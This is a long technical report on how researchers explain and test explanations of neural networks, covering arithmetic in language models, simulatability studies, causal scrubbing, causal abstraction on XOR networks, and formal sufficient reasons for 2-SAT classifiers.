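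Much of the disagreement between Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark comes from describing the model at different levels. For example, a neuron might be active when the first number is even. Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as following a rule about even numbers, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as reading the circle with period 2. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 could likewise be reading part of a larger circle. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features like these matter but consider them only part of a more complex mechanism. The paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku partly resemble both accounts, since they include a lookup table and, like the helix, separate a number's last digit from its size.

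The accounts still differ on whether the neurons are parts of one procedure that treats every pair of numbers alike, or whether each neuron applies its own rule and their combined output is usually correct. Finding the step that combines the two numbers would do much to settle this.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model treats August as 8, computes 8 + 6 = 14, and converts 14 to February, rather than moving six places around the circle on which language models represent the months. When they transferred the part of the activations that encodes the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they transferred the sum from a question about months into an addition problem, the model gave the predicted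 sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. Even when the model got the question about months wrong, the same transfer produced the right sum 63% of the time, so many of its mistakes occur in the conversion back to months.

The addition itself depends on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that MLP layer. The model uses the same neurons for plain sums, months, weekdays and hours. They fall into separate groups, each of which computes the sum for a circle of one period. This supports parts of both earlier accounts, since a few specialised neurons perform the addition, as Nikankin and colleagues claimed, and they specialise in the helix's circles.

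Feucht and colleagues also changed the positions on the circles directly. This moved the answers as predicted, but only after they made the circles ten times their natural size. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary of the work by Goodfire, the interpretability company where several of the researchers are based, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B is always right about months when the sum is at most 12, but only 36.3% of the time over all sums up to 96. Further training on the task sharpened the model's existing base-10 circles.

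### What a reader can predict

All these researchers ran interventions, but people still chose the labels, decided which details to leave out and judged whether the explanation was good enough. One way to make that judgement less subjective is to test what readers can do with an explanation. A model is simulatable to the extent that a person can predict its outputs on new inputs, and an explanation succeeds by this standard if it improves those predictions. In *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed two such experiments. In forward simulation, people see an explanation and an input and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and work out how the input would have to change to produce a different one.

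Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal ran both kinds of test in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). Students predicted the outputs of two kinds of classifier. One labeled film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. In the forward test, the students first studied examples without explanations and made predictions, which gave a baseline. They then studied examples with explanations and predicted again, with the explanations hidden so that they couldn't reveal the answers. In the counterfactual test, the students predicted the model's output for an altered version of an input they had just seen.

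Hase and Bansal compared five types of explanation over more than 2,100 responses and found clear benefits in only two cases. LIME, a method that lists the features that pushed a particular output one way or the other, raised accuracy on the census data by about 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of nearly 9. Explanations that pointed to similar past examples raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by nearly 10 points, with a similar margin. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones had helped. A reader who sincerely reports that an explanation helped may therefore be wrong, which is a strong reason not to rely on readers' impressions.

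Addition is especially hard to use in such tests because people can predict a correct sum without knowing anything about the model. Hase and Bansal handled a milder version of this problem by showing equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, so that knowing the right answer gave no advantage. A test on addition would similarly have to ask which sums GPT-J gets wrong and what it answers instead. None of the three studies of addition tested readers this way.

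Even that test might not show that the story about carrying the 1 is false. Someone who forgets to carry in 36 + 59 gets 85, and so does a model that combines a correct last digit with a rough estimate that is too low. A reader who believed the wrong account could therefore predict many of the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Simulatability measures whether an explanation helps readers predict outputs, and a false account of the steps can help them a lot.

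### Language models as judges

Testing explanations on people is slow and expensive, and a language model has far too many neurons for people to study one by one. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 instead of human judges. They showed GPT-4 passages of text on which a neuron in the older model GPT-2 XL was active, and had it write a short explanation, such as a topic the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then used only this explanation to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of other passages. They scored the explanation by how closely the predictions followed the neuron's real activity. This is a form of forward simulation in which GPT-4 predicts the activity of a single neuron, rather than a person predicting the output of the whole model.

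Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain all of GPT-2 XL's roughly 300,000 MLP neurons. Just over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, and the great majority scored poorly. Explanations written by human contractors also scored poorly in absolute terms, so GPT-4's limitations can't be the whole reason. Many neurons may have no short description in English.

Jing Huang and colleagues then examined the high-scoring explanations in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They tested each explanation literally, as a claim that the neuron is active on all texts that mention a concept and on no others. They also tested whether changing the neuron's activity affected how the model handled that concept. Even the explanations GPT-4 had scored highest had high error rates on the first test, and the neurons had little or no causal effect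 on the second.

These findings are compatible with the high scores. Predictions can closely match a neuron's activity on the passages where it is strongest but miss many weaker cases. A neuron can also track a concept that later layers read from somewhere else. Using a model as the judge made it practical to run the test on every neuron, but the test still measured only whether a description was useful for making predictions.

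### Virtues in place of impressions

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, look for criteria for judging an explanation that don't depend on how persuasive a reader finds it. They do so partly because two teams had published seemingly valid explanations of the same network that contradicted each other. They draw on the philosophy of science for a list of explanatory virtues, which they believe make an explanation more likely to be true, and define most of them mathematically.

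Accuracy is the probability of the observations if the explanation is true, and fruitfulness is the same probability for observations made later. Simplicity comes in three versions: the number of things the explanation assumes to exist, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small change to it would improve the balance

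log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

This penalises explanations that survive bad news by adding exceptions. Another virtue, co-explanation, measures how much better an explanation accounts for several observations together than for each on its own:

log P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) − [log P(x₁ | E) + … + log P(xₙ | E)]

Suppose E is the claim that one group of neurons handles the last digit in both sums and dates. If damaging these neurons spoils the sums, E makes errors in the dates more likely too, so the two observations count for more together than they would separately. Unification is this extra weight, averaged over the observations that could have been made.

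Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not grade the accounts of addition, but we can sketch how their criteria might apply. The helix looks simpler because it describes a number with nine quantities, whereas the bag of heuristics needs labels for thousands of neurons, and about 45% of the important neurons for each operator matter for that operator alone. The 28 shared neurons do well on co-explanation because they cover four tasks at once. Accuracy is hard to compare because each study measured it differently, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not specify how much loss of accuracy a gain in simplicity would justify. They acknowledge that the virtues can conflict and that finding the right measure of simplicity for interpretability remains an open question.

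Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a rubric to grade four general methods. They give circuit analysis, the approach closest to the studies of addition, good marks for accuracy and falsifiability but poor ones for unification, partly because researchers tend to explain one task at a time. They assigned these marks themselves, so the evaluation still depends on human judgement, though at an earlier stage.

The explanation that the model carries the 1 is short, consistent, falsifiable and hard to vary, and it covers every sum. Whether it is also accurate depends on what counts as an observation. It fits the model's correct answers very well, but it doesn't fit the model's internal values or the results of changing them. The virtues can help rank explanations that have already been tested against this internal evidence, but they can't replace the tests.

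### Could people understand everything that matters?

Judging explanations by human understanding makes sense only if there are explanations that people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjectured in their earlier paper that there are, and called this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The weak form, already mentioned, is that people can understand most of what matters. The strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a system that has learned explanatory knowledge, within some class of complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow people time, memory aids and other tools.

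The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which matter to the computation but have no effective translation into human terms. Their hope that such concepts are rare or absent rests on an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, and perhaps any mind above some threshold can likewise understand any other of its class. They don't define the classes, so nobody can prove or refute the principle. The analogy also has a weakness, because simulating a machine means following its steps. A person with enough paper could do that for any network, but following the steps of the straightforward explanation does not produce understanding.

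Addition offers the principle modest support. School trigonometry is enough to describe how a number can be stored as a set of positions on circles, although the method seems strange at first. But people had understood addition for thousands of years before they looked for it in a language model, and the researchers knew which waves to look for because others had found them in small networks. Expecting the same success with a task whose solution nobody knows would be risky. Some researchers now work on explanations that no person is meant to read.

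### How far to trust the reader

The best argument for human judgement is that without it, the straightforward explanation would be enough and there would be nothing left to explain. Our only reason to reject that explanation is that people learn so little from it. A formula also can't entirely decide which explanation is best. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue, that depends partly on what the person already understands, and even the choice of a measure of precision reflects somebody's aims.

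The best argument against having human readers judge explanations is that a false explanation can satisfy a reader completely. Carrying the 1 is a clear, familiar explanation that gives the right answer for every sum. The idea that a model counts around a circle of months was also attractive, and it had a real circle to support it. Readers could not have found either error by thinking harder about the explanation, and Hase and Bansal's students could not reliably tell which explanations had helped them.

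I find the second argument decisive about truth and the first decisive about purpose.

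## Bracket checking and XOR: testing an explanation by intervention

If readers can't reliably tell a true account of a network from a false one, accounts need a test that doesn't rely on readers' judgement. In the studies of addition, the researchers who proposed each account also chose the experiments that tested it. Two methods remove some of that choice by deriving the experiments from the account itself. *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, introduced one of them and tried it on a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets balances.

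### The bracket network

A string of brackets balances if its brackets pair up, each opening one with a later closing one, as in "(())()". Equivalently, the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones, and no initial stretch of it has more closing brackets than opening ones. The string "())(" meets the first condition but not the second, because its first three characters include two closing brackets and only one opening bracket.

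The network has three layers, each with two attention heads, and accepts up to 40 brackets. Chan and colleagues tested it on random strings, about 26% of them balanced. It got 99.99% right, with a loss of 0.0003.

They had already studied the weights and activations and arrived at a plausible account. The network works from the right-hand end. A head in the first layer computes, for each position, what proportion of the brackets from there to the end are opening ones. The MLP layers turn these proportions into yes-or-no results for two tests:

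- The count test asks whether the proportion for the whole string is exactly one half.
- The running test asks whether the proportion is at most one half at every position.

If a string passes the count test but has an initial stretch with more closing than opening brackets, the rest of the string must have more opening than closing brackets. The two tests together therefore classify every string correctly. Two later heads carry the result of the count test to the position where the network classifies the string, and a third head carries the result of the running test.

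### Swapping what should not matter

An account like this implies that parts of the network ignore most of the input. If a head carries only the result of the count test, replacing its output for one string with its output for another string that has the same result should not hurt the network's performance. Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps the account permits, choosing the replacements at random, and measures how well the network still performs.

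The string "(())" passes both tests. The two heads for the count test can take their outputs from any strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as "))((", and each head gets its own string. The head for the running test can take its output from "())", which is unbalanced but passes that test. Everything the account leaves out takes its values from a random string. The network never processes "(())", but if the account is right, it should still answer "balanced".

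One early component often feeds several later ones, and the explanation may allow different swaps for each. The method therefore first rewrites the computation as a tree, with a separate branch for every path, so each branch can have its own input.

Chan and colleagues repeated this for 2,000 strings and rescaled the average loss so that 100% is the untouched network's loss and 0% is a loss of 4.30. They got the 4.30 figure by shuffling the network's outputs among the strings.

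| Version of the account | Loss | Performance recovered | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Two heads carry the count test, one carries the running test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| B. As A, but the count test also requires an opening bracket at the start | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| C. As B, with details of how the network computes the count test | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| D. As B, with the running test split up by position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
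| E. As D, with corrected proportions | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| F. C and E combined | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

### What the losses revealed

The step from A to B corrected a real omission. A string that starts with a closing bracket can't balance, and the two heads for the count test also respond to this. Adding it to the account halved the loss on balanced strings, from 1.31 to 0.65. But Chan and colleagues point out that they couldn't have known from the 88% score alone that something was missing, because an incorrect feature that is closely correlated with the correct one can score nearly as well.

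Version D did badly because splitting the running test up by position lets the inputs to that test's head come from up to 40 different strings. The head detects a failure at any position, so a misleading signal from any one of those strings can change the verdict. The scrubbed network classified almost every string as unbalanced, and its loss on balanced strings was 3.61. Part of the problem was that the first-layer head also gives some weight to brackets on the left, which the explanation had ignored. Version E uses proportions adjusted for this and did better, and Chan and colleagues proved that the adjusted program still gives the right verdict on every string.

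It also gave a higher score to an account that was no better. When the researchers split each position's input in version D into components and drew these from separate strings, the score rose from 77% to 84%. A more specific account permits more swaps, so its score should normally fall, but here mixing the strings diluted the misleading signals. Chan and colleagues did not accept the gain as legitimate and suggested letting an adversary choose among the permitted swaps, so that an account couldn't benefit from a lucky mixture.

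The percentages are also hard to interpret. Always giving a 26% chance of "balanced", whatever the string, would produce a loss of 0.57, and versions D, E and F do worse than that. The researchers replied that the network is extremely confident, so each mistake adds a lot to the loss, and that lowering its confidence alone should make it do much better than the constant guess. The last column of the table supports them, since always answering "unbalanced" would be right only 74% of the time. Still, if the zero point were 0.57 instead of 4.30, version A would recover about 9% of the performance instead of 88%, and version B about 48% instead of 93%.

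A control experiment raises a similar doubt about version C, which depends on the first-layer head's output at the first bracket. Replacing that output with its value on a random string lowered the score by only four points, to 84%. In a later comment on *Causal Scrubbing*, one of the researchers wrote that their biggest regret was having thought they knew how to interpret these numbers.

### How a false account can pass

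In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) tried the method on small hand-built programs, where they knew the true account. One program added four digits in a fixed order. They tested accounts with all 24 possible orders, and the loss increased with the number of steps an account got wrong. But on other programs, completely false accounts got perfect scores.

Suppose the target is XOR and the network returns its first input, which is right half the time. Someone proposes that it returns its second input. Scrubbing keeps the second input fixed and draws the first at random, so the network is still right half the time. The average loss doesn't change, so the false explanation passes the test.

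That network does no better than guessing, but the same thing can happen with one that does better. Scheurer and colleagues built a program that adds up a list of numbers and then wrongly adds 2. The last number in the list is always 1 or −1. According to the false account, the program ignores the last number, so scrubbing replaces it at random. The error falls to 0 in a quarter of cases, rises to 4 in another quarter and stays at 2 in the rest. The average error is still 2, compared with 6 for random labels.

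Scheurer and colleagues call this cancellation. It can only happen in a network that makes errors, since a perfect one can't do better on some inputs to make up for doing worse on others. They recommend looking at the loss on each input separately. In the comments on their post, a Redwood researcher independently proposed judging an explanation by the worst set of swaps it permits, which would also catch these examples.

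Another commenter suggested comparing the scrubbed network's outputs with the original network's outputs rather than with the right answers. The Redwood researcher objected that this would penalise an explanation for leaving out noise that has no effect on average performance. *Causal Scrubbing* most often sets out to explain the network's low average loss on certain inputs, and an explanation of that can leave out the noise. The commenter replied that a component that makes no difference on these inputs might help or harm the network on others. I think the commenter is right if the purpose is to predict how a network will behave in new situations, which the Redwood researcher had given as a reason for wanting the explanation.

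Scrubbing also can't show whether a network uses quicksort or merge sort if the account contains only the step "sort the list", because any procedure that gives the same results on the tested inputs will pass. An account that breaks quicksort down into its steps would fail on a network that uses merge sort. Vague accounts are therefore more likely to pass than detailed ones, and the scores for the bracket network did fall when the researchers filled in the details of either test.

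The Redwood researcher also wrote that it would have been better to present causal scrubbing as a way to compute a strong prediction from an explanation, which we then compare with the facts. A false explanation can yield a true prediction, so passing the test is weaker evidence for an explanation than failing is against it.

### An interchange by hand

Causal scrubbing uses the proposed program only to decide which values may be swapped, and never compares the network's answers with the program's. Causal abstraction, the other method, makes corresponding changes to the network and the program and checks whether the effects also correspond. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed it for neural networks, building on definitions by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern, according to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*.

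The explanation here is a causal model, a set of variables that are each computed from earlier ones. A map links groups of units in the network to these variables. An intervention sets a variable to some value and recomputes the variables that depend on it. Roughly, the model is an abstraction of the network if every intervention on the model has a counterpart in the network and the two always lead to matching states. A stricter version, called a constructive abstraction, also requires each variable to have its own group of units, with no overlap between groups. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, a 2026 paper on constructive abstractions, explains that this requirement matters because agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where in the network each variable is.

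The usual test is the interchange intervention. A researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records the activations that supposedly hold a variable. The researcher then runs the network on another input, the base, and replaces its activations with the recorded ones. After making the same swap for the variable in the program, the researcher compares the program's final answer with the network's. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of all pairs of base and source for which the two answers match.

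The two-unit XOR network is small enough to do this by hand. It computes ReLU(x + y) − 2·ReLU(x + y − 1). A natural program for it is "or, but not both", with one variable P for "x or y", another variable Q for "x and y", and the answer "P and not Q". Let the first unit hold P and the second hold Q, and read any output above ½ as 1. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), we keep the first unit's value of 1 from the base and insert the second unit's value of 1 from the source. The network then outputs 1 − 2 = −1, which we read as 0. In the program, P is true and now Q is too, so the answer is also 0. Here are three of the 16 pairs:

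| Base | Source | First unit, from base | Second unit, from source | Network | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | −1, read as 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2, read as 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | −2, read as 0 | 0 |

The other 13 pairs also agree, and so do all 16 when we swap the first unit instead. If we wrongly suppose that the second unit holds y, only 9 of the 16 pairs agree.

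"Or, but not both" has a perfect score, although the earlier explanation of this network was that it counts the ones. The counting account also scores perfectly if the two units together represent the count, with activations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1) standing for 0, 1 and 2. Swapping both units replaces the whole hidden layer, so the network and the program both give the source's answer. Even "it measures the distance between x and y" passes for the same reason. That account fails only when we split the distance into ReLU(x − y) and ReLU(y − x) and look for each part. The hidden layer is identical for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it can't encode which input was larger.

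We could reject "or, but not both" by requiring exact outputs, since the program never produces −1 or 2. But a trained network seldom produces exact outputs, even without intervention.

### Tens of thousands of explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations can pass such tests. They trained tiny networks on logic functions so that they could go through the candidate explanations by computer. Their main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units each.

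They searched in two ways, following the two usual strategies in mechanistic interpretability. In the first, they looked for circuits, subsets of the units and connections that still compute XOR when the rest of the network is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to label every unit with a logic gate, such as "and", so that the labels fit the activations. Each circuit had 536 valid labellings on average, for a total of 45,543.

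The second strategy is to start from a program and look for units that could hold its variables. Méloux and colleagues tried two programs for XOR and found perfect interchange intervention accuracy for both. Together, the two programs fitted the network in 159 different ways.

The larger number makes the disagreement look greater than it is. In another XOR network, one unit takes its inputs from a unit labelled "not both" and a unit labelled "neither". Méloux and colleagues list one interpretation in which it computes "or" on these inputs, and another in which it copies the first. The two interpretations would give different outputs only if "neither" were true and "not both" false, which is impossible for real inputs. Most people would call these one explanation written in two ways. The 159 placements are harder to dismiss, because they held up under interventions and include two programs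 with different intermediate steps.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the network had fewer units to spare for each function, but the effect levelled off after four functions.

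To see whether the problem occurs only in toy tasks, Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. They concede that language models may be different, but argue that anyone who believes the problem disappears in larger models should show why.

### Fitting any algorithm to any network

In the XOR example, each variable belonged to particular units. Real networks often spread a variable over many units, so Geiger and colleagues allow an alignment map, an invertible function that converts a layer's activations into an equally long list of new numbers. The researcher swaps some of these numbers and converts the result back into activations. In practice, researchers choose the program first, then train the map until the network's answers after each swap match the program's. They usually restrict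 the map to linear functions, such as rotations, because they hypothesize that networks store information along straight directions.

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require that restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without it, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, given five assumptions:

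- The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as all strings of text do.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible answer.
- The network has room to give each variable in the algorithm a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one spare unit in each layer.
- The network gets the task right on every input.

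The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Under the second assumption, a layer's activations identify the input, so they are enough to calculate the value of any variable in any algorithm. The map stores the variable for that layer in one of its new numbers. It uses the spare numbers to record the earlier variables, including any changes from earlier swaps.

A swap may then produce a combination of numbers that no real input would. The map must convert this combination back into activations, and whoever constructs the map can choose which ones. They work out the algorithm's output after the swap, then choose activations that make the rest of the network produce the same output. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The score is perfect, but only because the map already contains the algorithm's outputs.

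The theorem does not apply to the two-unit XOR network, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same activations, which violates the second assumption. Sutter and colleagues argue that larger networks usually meet this assumption, and prove that transformers with random initial weights almost surely do if one ignores rounding.

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find, so they also trained some. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has a single intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. They tested it on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights. With a flexible non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy was perfect even in untrained models, whose weights are random. Untrained models can't do the task, so the last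 assumption of the theorem seems to matter little in practice.

In another task, the network was given two pairs of vectors and had to decide whether both pairs were equal or both unequal, as opposed to one of each. With linear maps, an algorithm that first compares the vectors within each pair fitted the early layers much better than the third, which suggested that the network made this comparison in the early layers. With non-linear maps, the algorithm fitted almost perfectly in every layer, so the fit no longer indicated where the comparison happened.

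The trained maps had limits. One algorithm for the second task, which begins by copying the first vector, never scored much above 50%. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to maps that were too small. More importantly, accuracy was low when they tested the sentence task on names that were not in the map's training data. The map had worked for new combinations of familiar names, but it hadn't captured a general way in which the model represents the order of names.

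### Restricting the maps, or living with several explanations

An obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. For the largest Pythia model, accuracy with a linear map rose during training roughly in step with the model's own ability, as expected if the map was finding something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this favours linear maps, but say they can't justify it formally. However, linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself did. They will also miss anything a network stores nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite the helix in language models as evidence that networks do store some things that way.

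Linearity may not be a sufficient safeguard either. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which a linear map can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable in the proposed account. In one experiment, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Finding such a parasite doesn't show that the real variable is absent, since the model might represent it non-linearly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts that alignment maps are not unique and allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector, which prevents them from amplifying a faint signal.

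Another reply is to prefer the simplest explanation that passes. Méloux and colleagues doubt this would settle much, because simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and it seems arbitrary to reject a quite different account for having one extra unit. Simplicity might be more useful for ruling out maps like the one in Sutter and colleagues' proof, which is enormously complicated. But researchers would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map. They faced the same choice with probes, small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations, and never agreed on an answer.

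One could also make the tests stricter. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an account to cover all of the network's states and to justify whatever it leaves out. Testing on new material takes less work. The map that failed on new names had passed every other test, so I would treat any alignment as provisional until someone has tested it this way.

The remaining option is to accept several explanations at once. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. On this view, an explanation only has to let people predict or control the network, and two that do so equally well are equally good. That is reasonable as long as the explanations agree. On inputs of 0 and 1, we can explain the XOR network equally well as counting the ones or as measuring the distance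 between the inputs. But if we set both inputs to ½, their sum is 1 and their distance is 0, so the first explanation predicts an output of 1 and the second predicts 0. The network outputs 1, as the first explanation predicts.

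## A single satisfiability verdict: reasons defined by logic

Most of the explanations so far describe how a network handles inputs in general, and researchers could still disagree about them after the experiments. A separate tradition, often called formal explainable AI, has the narrower aim of explaining one output at a time. It defines "reason" in logic, so software can check whether a proposed reason meets the definition.

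Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, motivate the approach with a story about two friends who apply to the same bank for a loan. The bank's software approves one application and declines the other, but explains both decisions by the same age and income ranges. Ranges that fit both decisions can't be the reason for either. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that popular methods of explaining classifiers make this mistake in up to 99.7% of cases for some datasets and models.

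Their definition rules it out. A classifier κ assigns a class to every input, and each input is a list of features. Suppose κ puts the input v in class c. A set X of features is sufficient for this verdict if

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c

A set of features X is sufficient if the class stays the same when we hold those features at their actual values and change the others however we like. The set of all features is always sufficient, so a sufficient reason must also be minimal, meaning that it stops being sufficient if we remove any feature from it.

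Marques-Silva and Ignatiev illustrate this with a network that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) and answers 1 if the result is positive. When each input is 0 or 1, the network computes the function "or". For the input (1, 0), the sufficient reason is x₁ = 1, because x₂ makes no difference when x₁ is 1. The input (1, 1) has two sufficient reasons, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, since either is enough by itself.

A contrastive reason is a minimal set of features whose values we could change, leaving the rest alone, to get a different class. For (1, 1), the only contrastive reason is the set of both features. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, distinguish five types of answer to "why not?", depending for instance on whether every change to the named features would alter the verdict or only a particular one. Sufficient and contrastive reasons determine each other,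 because the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive reason, and vice versa.

To find a sufficient reason, we start with all the features and test each one in turn. A solver looks for an input that agrees with v on the other remaining features but gets a different class. We drop the feature if no such input exists. One pass is enough because fixing more features never makes a sufficient set insufficient.

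### Reasons for "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable"

Satisfiability is a good case for applying the definition because we already know what certifies that a formula is satisfiable or unsatisfiable. We worked out the derivation below for this report rather than taking it from a published study.

Suppose a classifier decides 2-SAT for n variables without error. Its features are the 2n(n − 1) possible clauses that join literals of two different variables. A feature is 1 if the formula contains that clause and 0 if it doesn't. Adding a clause can make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable but never the reverse, so we only have to consider the worst case in each direction.

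If the formula is unsatisfiable, deleting every clause that isn't fixed gives it the best chance of becoming satisfiable. The verdict is therefore guaranteed exactly when the clauses fixed as present are unsatisfiable by themselves. Fixing a clause as absent doesn't help guarantee it. A sufficient reason for "unsatisfiable" is thus a minimal unsatisfiable set, a group of clauses from the formula that no assignment satisfies but that becomes satisfiable if any one is removed.

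If the formula is satisfiable, the worst case for that verdict is adding every clause we are free to add. The formula then stays satisfiable only if some assignment satisfies every clause in it, so we must keep out all the clauses that assignment makes false. For each pair of variables, an assignment makes exactly one clause false, the one whose two literals are both false. A sufficient reason for "satisfiable" is therefore the absence of the n(n − 1)/2 clauses that one satisfying assignment makes false, and there is one such reason for every satisfying assignment.

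With two variables there are only four clauses, and each assignment makes one of them false.

| Assignment | Clause it makes false |
|---|---|
| a true, b true | (not a or not b) |
| a true, b false | (not a or b) |
| a false, b true | (a or not b) |
| a false, b false | (a or b) |

The earlier example with the clauses (a or b), (a or not b) and (not a or b) is satisfiable because (not a or not b) is absent, so making both variables true satisfies the formula. The three clauses that are present are not part of the reason, since making both variables true would satisfy any combination of them. With all four clauses the formula is unsatisfiable, and the reason is that all four are present. A formula containing only (a or b) has three sufficient reasons, one for each assignment that satisfies it.

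So a sufficient reason for "satisfiable" is the familiar certificate, a satisfying assignment, written in an unusual and longer notation. For 20 variables, an assignment lists 20 truth values, while the reason lists 190 missing clauses out of 760 possible ones. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev consider size a general weakness of such reasons, because people can keep only a few items in mind. One remedy is to accept a set of features that makes the verdict highly probable rather than certain. Such sets can be smaller, but computing them exactly is so hard that Marques-Silva and Ignatiev consider it impractical for most models.

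### The function, not the mechanism

The definition refers to the classifier's inputs and outputs but not its weights, so two networks that compute the same function have identical reasons for every output. For example, one network might decide 2-SAT by following chains of implications and another by trying every assignment, but their sufficient reasons would be the same. For both the clock and the pizza, the sufficient reason for any answer is the pair of numbers, because changing either number alone changes the sum.

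For the XOR network, a sufficient reason adds little even to our understanding of the function. Changing either input changes the output, so the only sufficient reason is the entire input, which is a row of the table. With 30 inputs, it is all 30 values. The remark about counting ones explains every row at once, but it can't be a sufficient reason because it isn't a list of feature values.

Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues define a more general kind of reason in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*. A space explanation is any condition on the input that guarantees the class. Their example is a small network that takes three numbers between 0 and 4 and compares two hidden units, ReLU(2x₁ + x₃) and ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ − x₃). It answers c₁ if the first is at least four times the second. For the input (1, 1, 3), a sufficient reason is x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3, and a space explanation is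 x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4. The space explanation covers far more inputs and relates the features to each other. It guarantees c₁ because x₂ is at most 4, so the second unit is 0 whenever the condition holds.

By this wider definition, "the number of ones is odd" explains why the XOR network answers 1. But "the formula is satisfiable" also explains every correct verdict of "satisfiable", because belonging to a class is the weakest condition that guarantees it. Kolárik and colleagues accept that an explanation must be meaningful to people as well as correct. This requirement is sensible, but it brings back the human judgement that the logical definition had removed.

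Ignoring the mechanism also has advantages. Nobody has to choose an alignment map or decide which of thousands of circuits is the real one. A bank's customer may only want to know whether gender appears in any reason for a refusal, which is a question about the function. Because the reasons are defined by the function the network actually computes, they can also expose errors.

Suppose a network correctly classifies all 16 formulas over the four two-variable clauses, except that it calls the three-clause formula above unsatisfiable. Its answers then never depend on whether (not a or not b) is present. It correctly calls the formula with all four clauses "unsatisfiable", but its sufficient reason is the presence of the three clauses other than (not a or not b). Those three are satisfiable together, so the reason is wrong even though the verdict is right. The reason also reveals the error,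 because if the clauses in a network's reason for "unsatisfiable" can all be true together, the network misclassifies the formula made of just those clauses. Proofs about average accuracy address the separate question of how often a network errs.

### What it costs to find a reason

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard such questions are for different kinds of classifier with yes-or-no features. A decision diagram, which generalises a decision tree, tests one feature at a time. A perceptron compares a single weighted sum with a threshold. The last column is for networks with hidden layers of ReLU units.

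| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features sufficient? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can changing at most k features change the class? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| How many inputs with these feature values get class 1? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

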